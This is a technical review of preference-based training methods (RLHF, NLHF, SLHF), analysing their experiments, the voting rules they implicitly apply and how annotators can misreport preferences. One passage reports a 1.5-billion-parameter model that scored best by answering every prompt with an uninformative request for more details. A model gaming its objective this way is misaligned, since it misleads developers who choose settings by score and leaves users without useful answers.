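In a further test, the researchers treated each of the five attributes as a user with one taste. Each system generated up to five answers, and the user kept the one that its reward model scored highest. The starting model got the same number of tries. The table shows how often each trained system beat the starting model, averaged over the five users.

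| Answers generated | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 59.4% | 46.4% | 40.3% | 36.6% | 33.8% |
| Nash-MD-PG | 72.6% | 71.8% | 72.0% | 71.9% | 71.8% |
| SLHF | 73.8% | 77.3% | 77.3% | 76.7% | 76.5% |

RLOO falls behind because further samples of the same message add nothing. SLHF is the only system whose lead grows, although all of the growth comes with the second answer, the first that the Follower writes. Its win rates on individual attributes change more than the average. Between one and five answers, SLHF's win rate rises from 67 to 80 percent on correctness and from 69 to 79 percent on helpfulness, but falls from 71 to 59 percent on complexity. Nash-MD-PG's win rates on correctness and helpfulness barely change. The Follower's replies seem to improve the content of the answers but make them somewhat less simple, a tradeoff most users would probably welcome.

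The weight κ trades one role against the other. On validation prompts for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, the two roles beat the starting model this often:

| κ | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.1% | 78.4% |
| 5 | 72.3% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 71.0% | 78.3% |

Raising κ from 1 to 5 helps the Follower and hurts the Leader, and raising it to 10 hurts both. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, κ = 1 scored best by far, at 85 percent for both roles, but the model had learned to answer every prompt with a short, uninformative request for more details. Pásztor and colleagues observe that the algorithm had optimised its objective effectively even though the answers were undesirable. A developer who chose κ by score alone would have picked this setting.

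### What happens as the models grow

SLHF compares less favorably with Nash-MD-PG in larger models. For these runs, the researchers kept κ at 5 and trained SLHF for 2,000 steps and Nash-MD-PG for 1,500. They again used the five HelpSteer2 reward models for both training and evaluation.

| Parameters | Leader against Nash-MD-PG | Follower against Nash-MD-PG | Follower against Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
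| 0.5 billion | 50.3% | 59.4% | 60.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 37.7% | 51.1% | 68.7% |
| 3 billion | 36.2% | 49.3% | 68.8% |

At 3 billion parameters, SLHF needs two answers to match what Nash-MD-PG achieves with one. The Leader clearly loses to Nash-MD-PG and loses by even more to its own Follower.

A large win for the Follower doesn't by itself mean that the training has failed. When preferences form a cycle, even the best Leader loses to the best reply, as A loses to C by 60 to 40. But the Leader is supposed to find the responses that do best against the Follower's replies, and at 3 billion parameters Nash-MD-PG's answers did better, winning 50.7 percent of comparisons with those replies while the Leader's won 31.2 percent. The comparison is imperfect because the Follower had seen the Leader's answers but not Nash-MD-PG's. In the smallest model, though, seeing the opponent's answer changed the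 Follower's results by less than one percentage point. The larger Leaders were therefore probably well short of the equilibrium. Pásztor and colleagues report that the 3-billion-parameter Leader was still improving when they stopped training for lack of computing power. They suggest that a different κ would help the 1.5-billion-parameter Leader, though it might make the Follower worse.

### An 8-billion-parameter model with outside judges

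In their largest run, Pásztor and colleagues kept the judge separate from the source of the training signal. They started from a version of Tulu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, that had been trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. Skywork-Critic, a 70-billion-parameter model that compares pairs of answers, supplied the preferences during training.

Two benchmarks then tested the result. In AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 chooses between a model's answer and a baseline answer. GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, so the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate. IFEval uses a program to check whether answers obey explicit instructions, such as a length limit or a required keyword.

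| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | IFEval accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 before preference training | 8.83% | 14.26% | 67.46% |
| SLHF Leader | 35.04% | 25.59% | 71.71% |
| SLHF Follower | 44.57% | 34.47% | 61.92% |
| Tulu 3 with direct preference optimization | 33.37% | 40.15% | 75.23% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 48.18% | 36.99% | 71.53% |

Pásztor and colleagues emphasise the length-controlled win rates, and correcting for length is sensible when the judge is biased towards long answers. On this measure, the Follower beats every model of similar size that they list except Google's Gemma. Its 11-point lead over the version of Tulu 3 trained with direct preference optimization, which started from the same model and used the same prompts, depends entirely on the correction, because that version has the higher raw win rate. The Leader's raw rate is also below those of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct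 (29.91 percent) and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (26.69 percent).

The Follower also obeys explicit instructions less often than the model it was trained from. Part of this loss comes from the task of revising an answer. When that model received its own answer with an instruction to improve it, its IFEval accuracy fell from 67.46 to 59.89 percent, possibly because the prompt was longer. Training recovered about two points. A developer who needs exact formatting would do better to use the Leader's answer, and Pásztor and colleagues suggest adding a reward for following instructions that a program can check.

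Even with independent judges, the run doesn't show how much the sequential game contributed. The Leader's length-controlled win rate rose by 26 points, but any method that trains on a strong critic's preferences might produce a similar gain. The researchers did not train an RLHF or NLHF model on the same critic at this size, and the version of Tulu 3 trained with direct preference optimization learned from different feedback, including answers and judgments from frontier models.

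In a small outside comparison, Formenti and colleagues trained an SLHF Leader and an NLHF policy from the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, using the same 2,000 prompts and preference model. On 500 new prompts, the judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, preferred the Leader 54.9 percent of the time, whereas the Leader of that size in the original experiments won only 37.7 percent. Training was much shorter than in the original experiments, at 63 steps, and the judge had also labelled the data for the preference model. The lead is only a little more than two standard errors, without accounting for differences between training runs. The test also left out the Follower, which accounts for most of SLHF's advantage in the original experiments.

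## Working out which voting rule the training applies

RLHF, NLHF and SLHF can favour different responses even when trained on the same comparisons, because they resolve disagreements among annotators differently. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes that every objective for learning from preferences implicitly defines a collective decision rule. In the example with 100 annotators, the three methods apply rules already known in voting theory, and with light penalties they produce three different results.

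### RLHF and the Borda count

In the 18th century, Jean-Charles de Borda proposed giving an option one point for each option a voter ranks below it. With three options, a first place earns two points and a second place earns one. The 100 annotators give B 110 points, A 105 and C 85. Ranking the responses by average win rate gives the same order. The table counts a response's comparison with itself as a tie.

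| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.517 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.533 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.450 |

A Bradley-Terry reward model ranks responses in this order too, provided the data compare all pairs equally often and the model can give each response any score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Where the training loss is lowest, every response y satisfies

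average over y' of σ(r(y) − r(y')) = average over y' of p(y ≻ y')

The right side is the average win rate. The left side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a response with a higher average win rate gets a higher score.

For the 100 annotators, the fitted scores are about 0.07 for A, 0.13 for B and −0.20 for C. These scores imply that 52 annotators prefer B to A, 57 prefer A to C and 58 prefer B to C, but the true numbers are 35, 40 and 75. The scores get two of the three majorities wrong, while ranking A over B over C would get only one wrong. B comes first because its large win over C makes up for its loss to A.

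Training the policy magnifies the small gap between A and B. If the reference policy gives A, B and C equally often and τ = 0.1, the trained policy gives B 65 percent of the time, A 33 percent and C 2 percent. At τ = 0.01, it gives B more than 99 percent of the time.

Halpern and colleagues say the Borda rule favours broad acceptability. B is the first or second choice of 75 annotators, compared with 65 for A and 60 for C. Critics usually say the rule rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

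Some developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. Halpern and colleagues point out that this produces a different rule, Copeland's rule, which ranks each response by how many others it beats. A, B and C each beat one other response, so they get the same score, and training leaves the reference policy unchanged.

### How the choice of comparisons changes the winner

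Developers usually use a model to generate the responses being compared, and the model produces some responses more often than others. If both responses in each pair come from the same distribution, the reward model ranks responses by their win rate against that distribution.

| Share of A, B and C among compared responses | Win rate of A | Win rate of B | Win rate of C | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
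| One third each | 0.517 | 0.533 | 0.450 | B |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 0.550 | 0.525 | 0.400 | A |
| 70%, 15%, 15% | 0.508 | 0.433 | 0.533 | C |
| 50%, 20%, 30% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | Three-way tie |

Showing B more often makes B lose, because A beats B and is then compared with it more often. The last row uses the Nash mixture, and every response wins exactly half the votes against that mixture.

Any of the three responses can also come first, depending on which pair is missing from the data, and the errors are then much larger. The reward model scores A 1.72 above C if A and C are never compared, B 1.50 above A if A and B are never compared, and C 1.02 above B if B and C are never compared. When all pairs were equally represented, the gap between first and second place was only 0.07.

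### NLHF and the maximal lottery

A *maximal lottery* is a probability mix over options that, on average, gets at least as many votes as any other mix when the two are compared head to head. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proves that NLHF without penalties selects one, with each indifferent person counting as half a vote for each side. For the 100 annotators, the maximal lottery is the Nash mixture of 50 percent A, 20 percent B and 30 percent C.

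The lottery mixes responses only when there is no Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues show that, if there are no exact ties, it then mixes at least three. If the preference model is accurate, the lottery doesn't depend on how often each pair of responses appears in the data.

### SLHF and the minimax rule

The rule that SLHF applies follows from its objective. Without penalties, the Follower answers each response y with the reply that leaves y the fewest votes, so the Leader solves

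max over y, min over y' of p(y ≻ y')

This is almost the definition of the *minimax* rule, also called maximin or the Simpson-Kramer method. *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (2024) defines an option's maximin score as the fewest votes it gets against any other option. The option with the highest score wins.

The only difference from the minimax rule is that the Follower may repeat the Leader's response, which caps every score at 0.5. The cap lowers the score only of a response that beats all the others. Every other response loses to that one and scores below 0.5, so the cap doesn't change the winner. The unpenalised Leader therefore still applies the minimax rule.

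A wins with the 40 votes it gets against C. In this cycle, only the people who rank a response first prefer it to its strongest rival, so the example can't distinguish minimax from *plurality*, which picks the response with the most first-place votes. Suppose instead that 40 people rank A over B over C, 35 rank C over B over A, and 25 rank B over C over A. Plurality still picks A, but minimax picks B, because B beats A by 60 to 40 and C by 65 to 35.

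*Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting* (2023) proves that with m options, the minimax winner gets at least 1/m of the votes against any rival. This guarantees a third of the votes with three responses, but only 5 percent with 20. The Leader's choice, which Pásztor and colleagues describe as the "least exploitable" response, may therefore still be very exploitable.

### How penalties blend the rules

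Raising the Follower's penalty τ_F moves SLHF from minimax towards a Borda count, because the Leader's effective reward shifts from its worst vote to its average vote. When τ_F is fairly large, expanding the logarithmic formula for that reward gives approximately

r(y) ≈ average vote − variance of the vote / (2τ_F)

The average and variance are taken over replies from the reference policy. If that policy gives A, B and C equally often, B's average is 0.0167 higher than A's, but its variance is also higher, at 0.027 compared with 0.011. The approximation therefore predicts that A and B tie at τ_F = 0.5.

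The exact condition is

exp(−0.40/τ_F) + exp(−0.65/τ_F) = exp(−0.35/τ_F) + exp(−0.75/τ_F)

and it holds at the value of about 0.47 given earlier, where the Leader switches from the minimax winner, A, to the Borda winner, B.

The large-penalty rule is an exact Borda count only if the Follower's reference policy does not depend on the Leader's response. In practice, the reference model is given the response and an instruction to improve it. Each response is therefore compared with a different set of replies, and a response that is hard for the reference model to improve has an advantage.

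A KL penalty has a similar effect on NLHF. The equilibrium policy satisfies

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(p(y ≻ π) / τ)

where p(y ≻ π) is the win rate of y against the policy itself. If τ is large, the policy stays close to its reference, so training favours whatever has the highest win rate against the reference policy. With a uniform reference policy, A and B each appear 35 percent of the time at τ ≈ 0.49. B is the most common answer above that value and A below it.

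Strong penalties therefore make the three methods agree more often. Pásztor and colleagues used a penalty of only 0.001 in their main experiments, so differences between the rules could matter there.

### What each rule guarantees

A *Condorcet loser* is an option that loses to every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. *Clones* are options that every voter ranks next to one another, such as several wordings of one answer. The table describes the rules without penalties. For Borda, it describes the case where all pairs are compared equally often.

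| | Borda (RLHF) | Maximal lottery (NLHF) | Minimax (SLHF Leader) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result for the 100 annotators | B | A 50%, B 20%, C 30% | A |
| Always picks a Condorcet winner | No | Yes | Yes |
| Never picks a Condorcet loser | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unaffected by exact copies | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unaffected by clones that people have strong preferences between | No | Yes | No |
| Gives a single answer, ties aside | Yes | Only if there is a Condorcet winner | Yes |

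The Borda rule can fail to choose a Condorcet winner even when no cycle exists. Suppose 60 people rank A over B over C and 40 rank B over C over A. A beats both other responses by 60 to 40, so NLHF and SLHF choose it. But B's average win rate is 0.633 and A's is 0.567, so RLHF chooses B. A developer might reasonably prefer either result, because A is the favourite of 60 people but the last choice of the other 40, while B is nobody's last choice.

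Minimax can pick a Condorcet loser. Suppose there is a fourth response, D, that 49 of 100 people rank first and 51 rank last. Of the 100, 34 rank the other three A over B over C, 33 rank them B over C over A, and 33 rank them C over A over B. D is the Condorcet loser because it loses to each of the others by 51 to 49, so its worst result is 49 votes. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, and their worst results are 34, 33 and 33 votes. Minimax picks D because its worst result is the highest, although a majority ranks it last.

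*Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (2018) discusses an 11-voter case of the same kind and argues that it is no reason to reject the rule, since the winner loses every contest by only one vote. That defence makes sense if the aim is to avoid large defeats, which is what SLHF trains for. But a developer who expects the Leader's answer to win a majority against at least one alternative would be wrong to rely on that defence.

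### Near-identical responses

Language models produce many versions of the same answer, so clones matter more in preference training than in most elections. Adding one exact copy of B to the example gives A another opponent that it beats, which makes A the Borda winner with an average of 0.550 to B's 0.525.

Halpern and colleagues describe a way to reduce this sensitivity by giving less weight to responses that are similar to many others. If B and its copy each count half, B wins again. The method requires a measure of how similar two responses are, so the developer has to decide which differences matter.

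Adding exact copies of an answer doesn't change its total probability under maximal lotteries, but adding near-copies can change how that probability is divided. If A′ does as well as A against B and C, and 51 percent of people prefer A′ to A, the lottery moves A's whole 50 percent to A′, however similar the two answers are. Users would hardly notice, but a developer tracking the original wording would see its probability fall to zero.

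For minimax, the effect depends on how large the majorities between the versions are. For example, A could be replaced with A₁, A₂ and A₃, which all 100 annotators rank together where A used to be. If 34 people rank them A₁ over A₂ over A₃, 33 rank them A₂ over A₃ over A₁, and 33 rank them A₃ over A₁ over A₂, each version loses to another by about two to one. Their worst results are 34, 33 and 33 votes, so B now wins because its worst result is 35. Three versions that make the same point but differ in tone or length could produce such a split.

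If people barely distinguish the versions, each gets about half the votes against the others and still does worst against C. Halpern and colleagues define robustness to approximate clones as requiring that near-duplicates get nearly the same reward and that adding one barely changes the other rewards. The unpenalised Leader's reward meets both conditions if small changes to a response change people's preferences only slightly, because a near-copy then wins almost the same votes as the original, whether it is the response or the reply.

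*The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) gives a version of minimax that clones can't affect. It scores sets of options by their strongest defeat from outside the set, ignoring defeats within it, and keeps every option that belongs to a best-scoring set. For the 100 annotators, {A} and {A, B} tie for the best score, because the strongest defeat of each set is by C, which 60 annotators prefer to A. The method therefore keeps both A and B, so the developer still needs a way to choose between them.

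### Reward models that must generalise

The match between RLHF and Borda assumes that a reward model can score every response separately. A real reward model calculates scores from shared parameters, so changing one score changes others.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study rewards that are a weighted sum of fixed features, where each annotator's preferences also follow such a sum. They show that Bradley-Terry training can rank y above y' even if every annotator prefers y', although any single annotator's weights would rank the pair correctly. This can happen because training fits one set of weights to all comparisons, and the pair may differ mainly in features that have little effect on the total loss.

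*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that Ge and colleagues restored the guarantee by adapting a more complex voting rule to linear rewards. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes a practical algorithm that reduces reversals of both unanimous and majority preferences. It did better than linear Bradley-Terry training on synthetic and real data, including data with cycles. The algorithm relies on linear programs, which require a lot of computation when there are many responses.

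These results are a reason to test a trained reward model directly on pairs where almost all annotators agree. Although the training loss corresponds to Borda in theory, the trained network may not follow it.

### How much welfare each method can lose

Votes don't show how strongly people feel. If 60 people slightly prefer A and 40 would be badly served by it, choosing A may lower average satisfaction.

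Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this loss. They give every user a utility between 0 and 1 for each response and assume that a user prefers y to y' with probability σ(β(u(y) − u(y'))). At β = 5, a user who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one more than 99 percent of the time, while a user who is nearly indifferent chooses almost at random. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means users may get only half the average utility they could have had.

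Some distortion is unavoidable. Take β = 5 and suppose that 2.47 percent of users get a utility of 1 from response a and 0 from every other response. Everyone else gets 0 from a and 0.01 from each of the others. Every comparison then splits 50–50, because even a strong preference can only make the minority choose a almost every time. The average utility of a is about 0.0247, while that of every other response is about 0.0098. With many responses and one comparison per user, no method can identify a, so average utility is about 2.5 times lower than it would be with a.

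Gölz and colleagues prove that NLHF never does worse than this unavoidable factor. They use the inequality

p(x ≻ y) − 1/2 ≤ β(L · U(x) − ℓ · U(y))

where U is average utility, L = 1/4 and ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β. The Nash policy wins at least half the votes against the policy with the highest welfare, so putting the Nash policy in place of x makes the left side at least zero. Its welfare is therefore at least ℓ/L times the highest possible. The distortion is at most

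L/ℓ = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is 1.08 at β = 1 and 2.53 at β = 5.

RLHF without a KL penalty can lose about twice as much as NLHF when β is large. Gölz and colleagues proved an upper bound that grew with β², but *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) reduced it to twice the NLHF bound for an ordinary Borda count. The same bound applies to Copeland's rule. Plurality does much worse, because its possible loss grows with the number of options or exponentially with β, whichever is smaller.

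The proof for NLHF also covers an SLHF Leader that picks a Condorcet winner, since that response wins at least half the votes against any other. If there is no Condorcet winner, minimax ensures only that the Leader's worst defeat is no larger than the worst defeat of the highest-welfare response. Applying the inequality to both defeats shows that the Leader gets at least a fraction 2ℓ/L − 1 of the highest possible welfare. At β = 1, this guarantees 85 percent, compared with 92 percent for NLHF. Above about β = 3.8, the bound guarantees nothing, though the true loss may be smaller than the bound allows.

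Alipour and Goyal also prove that any deterministic rule based on rounded pairwise results has a distortion of at least about 0.625β when β is large, compared with about 0.5β for NLHF. Minimax with rounded votes is one such rule, so giving one consistent answer lowers worst-case welfare.

### When comparisons and outputs come from different sources

The results for RLHF get worse when a KL limit keeps the policy close to its reference. Gölz and colleagues construct cases in which RLHF's distortion grows exponentially with β, while NLHF keeps the same guarantee relative to the best policy within the KL limit.

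In the example with 100 annotators, suppose the reference policy almost never writes C, and the KL limit keeps C rare. The choice is then effectively between A and B, and 65 annotators prefer A. But if the training data compare all three responses equally often, the reward model scores B above A because B does well against C. RLHF therefore chooses B, even though users will hardly ever see C.

Drawing the comparisons from the reference policy would fix the problem in this example. If A and B each make up nearly half of the compared responses, A's win rate is 0.575 and B's is 0.425, so RLHF chooses A. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues prove a general version of this result for RLHF with a cap on rewards. They attribute the exponential loss to the mismatch between the comparison data and the reference policy. When the two distributions match, the distortion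 grows only in proportion to β, the best possible rate up to a constant factor. A developer using RLHF can avoid the most severe losses by collecting comparisons of responses that the model is likely to produce.

Collecting more information from each person can also help. Halpern and colleagues report that, with only one comparison per annotator, a group of indifferent people looks the same as a group evenly split between strong opposing views. Two comparisons per annotator can be enough to identify the types of people under certain conditions, and the time people take to choose may indicate how strongly they feel.

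Another option is to give different answers to different groups. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the NLHF guarantee to every group in a chosen list, even if the groups overlap. In a test using people's ratings of four coffees and simulated training comparisons, the worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under NLHF. If a developer could tell the three groups of annotators apart, each group could get its favourite response, and there would be no cycle to resolve.

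### How often cycles occur

The importance of choosing between NLHF and SLHF depends on how often there is no Condorcet winner, because both methods select the Condorcet winner when one exists and penalties are negligible. RLHF can differ from both even without a cycle, as in the 60–40 example, so the choice of method would still matter if cycles were rare.

The evidence for cycles is strongest when developers combine different criteria. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters ranking language models, and found widespread cycles. But it counted a subject as cyclic if any set of three measures produced even one cycle, so the result doesn't give the share of comparisons affected. Pásztor and colleagues found cycles in 57 percent of prompts, but that figure has a similar limitation.

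Individual AI judges are also inconsistent. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long-form answers, GPT-4o's preferences violated transitivity in 4.7 percent of tests, Llama-4's in 12.2 percent and Gemini-2.5's in 15.3 percent. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) attributes such cycles to a mixture of several consistent rankings, much like the three groups of annotators. A developer who replaces human annotators with an AI judge may therefore introduce cycles that the humans' preferences don't have.

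Some experiments construct cycles deliberately. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), for example, picks three responses that each beat one of the others on a different quality, such as honesty or helpfulness. This tests whether a preference model can learn a cycle but doesn't show how common cycles are.

None of these studies measures how often majority preferences form cycles among a model's likely responses to ordinary prompts. A developer can estimate this by having the same group compare every pair in a small set of responses, then checking whether one response beats all the others by more than sampling error. If one usually does, SLHF's way of resolving cycles will rarely matter, and the main reason to use SLHF will be its Follower.

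## Collecting preferences from people who may misreport them

The vote counts for A, B and C assume that all 100 annotators report their rankings honestly. An annotator who knows how the developer will combine the rankings may get a better result by misreporting theirs. This creates another Stackelberg game. The developer, as Leader, commits to a *mechanism*, a rule that turns the reports into a trained model and possibly payments, and the annotators respond by choosing what to report.

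The annotators also respond to one another. An annotator may gain from lying only if enough others lie too, or only if few do. To predict what a mechanism will produce, the developer has to find an equilibrium among the annotators, and there can be several. A strategyproof mechanism makes this analysis unnecessary, because each annotator does at least as well by being honest whatever the others report.

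SLHF does not protect against misreporting. Its Follower is a rival response written by a model, and the game takes the annotators' votes as given. Under the 100 rankings, A is the response that loses by the smallest margin to its strongest rival, but a group that dislikes A can change the rankings the developer sees by misreporting its own.

### The revelation principle

Suppose a developer gives annotators a questionnaire, and each annotator has a way of answering it that is best for them whatever the others do. The developer could instead ask annotators for their true preferences and promise to fill in the questionnaire as each of them would have. Nobody would gain by lying, because the developer would already be answering in their interest. So a mechanism that asks for preferences directly can produce any result the questionnaire can, with honesty as everyone's best report. Economists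 call this the *revelation principle*. Allan Gibbard published a version in 1973, and later work extended it to equilibria in which a person's answer is best only given how the others answer. A developer who wants to know what any mechanism could achieve therefore needs to examine only those that ask for preferences directly and give no one a reason to lie.

The argument fails if the developer can break its promise. Suppose the developer announces that it will draw one annotator at random and train the model to give that person's favourite response. Honesty is best under this rule, since a report matters only when its author is drawn. But after collecting the honest rankings, the developer decides that a Borda count would be fairer and trains the model to give B. The 40 annotators who rank A first could have prevented this by misreporting, and they will misreport if they suspect that the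 developer will change the rule. Without commitment, the developer may use honest reports against the people who gave them, so asking directly may no longer work as well as asking indirectly.

### How the annotators can beat each rule

All three of the voting rules behind RLHF, NLHF and SLHF reward some of the 100 annotators for lying.

| Rule, without penalties | Honest result | Misreport | New result |
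|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax (SLHF Leader) | A | The 35 who rank B over C over A report C over B over A | C |
| Maximal lottery (NLHF) | A 50%, B 20%, C 30% | The same | C |
| Borda (RLHF) | B | Between 6 and 19 of the 40 who rank A over B over C report A over C over B | A |

If everyone reports honestly, A wins under minimax, and the 35 rank A last. They can't make B win, because 65 annotators prefer A to it. If they all move C to the top, C still beats A by 60 to 40 and now beats B by the same margin. That makes C the Condorcet winner, and the 35 prefer it to A. Neither of the other groups then gains by changing its report, because the 25 have their favourite and the 40 can't overturn a majority of 60.

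Only 16 of the 35 need to misreport to replace A with C, because C's worst result is then 41 votes and A's is 40. With 15 misreports the two tie at 40, so one more annotator can decide the outcome by lying. Minimax therefore isn't strategyproof, although no single annotator could change the result if everyone else were honest.

The maximal lottery is easier to manipulate. If one of the 35 reports C over B over A, the lottery becomes 49.0 percent A, 20.4 percent B and 30.6 percent C. B and C, which this annotator prefers to A, both become more likely, because A's share depends on B's margin over C and the lie reduces that margin. An annotator can gain this way without coordinating with anyone. If 24 of them lie, the lottery chooses A only 4 percent of the time, B 38 percent and C 58 percent. If all 35 lie, it always chooses C and never B, so most of them would be better off if some stayed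 honest.

Under Borda, B leads A by 110 points to 105. Each of the 40 voters who moves B to the bottom takes one point from B and gives it to C. If six do this, A wins. But if more than 20 do it, C overtakes A and all 40 get their last choice. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes the same incentive to misreport for reward models that pool comparisons from people with different preferences.

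Lying under the Borda count is risky for annotators who can't predict what the rest of their group will report. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) notes that voters may have less reason to misreport when they know little about the other voters or the voting rule. A developer could try to discourage misreporting by keeping the rule secret, but then annotators couldn't verify that honesty is safe.

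### Whether people do this

The clearest experimental evidence comes from *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas et al., 2024), in which 750 people listened to songs on a custom music player. Some participants were told that the player's algorithm mainly used "likes" and "dislikes", and others that it mainly used listening time. The first group used the two buttons 1.9 times as much as the second. Participants also behaved differently when they expected personal recommendations at the end, which suggests that they were trying to influence the recommendations and weren't just following instructions. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said that they adapt their behaviour in this way on real platforms. Some said that they ignore songs they like so that the platform won't recommend too many similar ones.

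Those listeners were shaping their own recommendations. A paid annotator has a weaker motive to misreport, because they have only a tiny influence on a model that mostly other people will use. A coordinated group with a political or commercial aim may be an exception. The experiment shows that people respond to what they believe about an algorithm, but not how often annotators lie to steer a language model.

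Annotators also have reasons to misreport besides steering the outcome. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports that when OpenAI chose annotators for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, it tended to reject candidates who agreed with its researchers less than 75 percent of the time. Someone who wants to keep such a job has a reason to report what the researchers would prefer, even when they disagree.

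Other annotators may have no stable preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) examined two RLHF datasets and found that inconsistent answers leaned systematically in one direction. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6 percent of prompts. A strategyproof mechanism wouldn't fix this, because it removes the incentive to lie but doesn't help people form an opinion.

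### What strategyproofness costs

Suppose a voting rule picks a single winner, at least three options can win, and voters may have any ranking. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that such a rule is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, which always picks the favourite of one fixed voter.

Randomising helps a little. Gibbard showed that a strategyproof randomised rule must be a lottery over simple rules, each of which either depends on only one person's report or chooses between only two fixed options. Drawing one of the 100 annotators at random and using their favourite is strategyproof, and gives A 40 percent of the time, B 35 percent and C 25 percent. Discarding C in advance and holding a majority vote between A and B is also strategyproof, but it ignores the fact that 25 people like C best.

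Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues apply these theorems to preference training in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In their model, each of k labelers has a reward function that is a weighted sum of known features. Each labeler compares n pairs of responses and may answer as if their weights were different. The developer wants to maximise social welfare, the average of the labelers' true rewards.

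A labeler can gain by lying about their preferences. In a small example, responses are scored on brevity and detail. Response a scores 0.5 on each, and response b scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on detail. One labeler cares only about brevity and the other only about detail, each with a weight of 1. If both are honest, a has a total reward of 1 and b has 0.75, so a developer who maximises the total picks a. Now the first labeler claims to dislike detail as much as they like brevity. The reported weights on detail cancel out, b wins by 0.75 to 0.5, and the first labeler's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the true total falls from 1 to 0.75. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a similar pair of responses to show that labelers can also manipulate training that maximises the reward of the worst-off labeler.

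They also construct a case in which one labeler makes the policy worthless to everyone else. Suppose 99 of 100 labelers each give a feature a weight of 1/99, and response a has almost one unit of it. The remaining labeler doesn't value this feature and slightly prefers response b, which is worth 0.01 to them and nothing to the others. But b also has almost one unit of a feature that nobody values. If the lone labeler claims to give that feature a weight of 1, the reported total for b slightly exceeds the total for a, and the true total reward drops from about 1 to 0.01.

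This works because the lone labeler can claim as strong a preference as the other 99 have together. A developer could block it by rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall length. The method still wouldn't be strategyproof, though, because the brevity lie would still succeed.

More fundamentally, any strategyproof method can achieve, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible welfare, where k is the number of labelers. Suppose a dictatorship always selects one labeler's favourite response, which is worth 1 to that labeler and nothing to anyone else, while everybody values another response at almost 1. With 100 labelers, the dictatorship achieves about 1 percent of the possible welfare. A rule that chooses between two fixed responses can do even worse, because both may be worthless to everyone. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, since the loss occurs even when the developer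 knows everyone's reported preferences exactly.

The bound is also attainable. If rewards are never negative, picking a labeler at random and using their favourite outcome gives each person their favourite with probability 1/k, which guarantees at least 1/k of the best welfare.

The preprint's proof for randomised policies has a gap because it treats every one-person rule as a dictatorship. Drawing a labeler and then picking one of their top two responses with equal probability is also strategyproof, and it achieves about half the best welfare in the proof's test case. That share falls to about 1/k when each labeler has two private favourites and the response that everyone likes comes third. The rule therefore doesn't refute the bound, but the proof needs a harder test case.

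### Replacing the mean with a median

The impossibility results allow people to have any preferences at all. When the possible preferences are more restricted, honest rules can do better.

Suppose three raters say how detailed answers should be, and each wants the result to be as close as possible to their own value. Their true values are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. If the developer uses the mean, honest reports give 0.5, but the first rater can pull it down to 0.2 by reporting −0.7. If the developer uses the median, honest reports give 0.4. The first rater can't lower the median, because any report below 0.4 leaves it unchanged and any report above 0.4 raises it.

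The difference follows from a general result in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026), which adapts a classical theorem to show that a mechanism is strategyproof exactly when it works like a menu. The other people's reports determine which results a person can obtain, and the mechanism gives that person their favourite among them. Under the median, the first rater can obtain any value from 0.4 to 0.9, given the other two reports, and an honest report of 0.2 produces 0.4, the closest available value. Under the mean, the rater can obtain any value by choosing the right report, but an honest report doesn't produce the best one.

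Kleine Buening and colleagues use a median in their own method, the *Pessimistic Median of MLEs*, where MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate:

1. Estimate each labeler's weights separately from that labeler's comparisons.
2. Around each estimate, mark out the set of weights that the comparisons make plausible.
3. For every combination of plausible weights, take the median across labelers of the weight on each feature. This gives a set of plausible medians.
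4. Choose the policy whose reward is highest under the plausible median that is worst for it.

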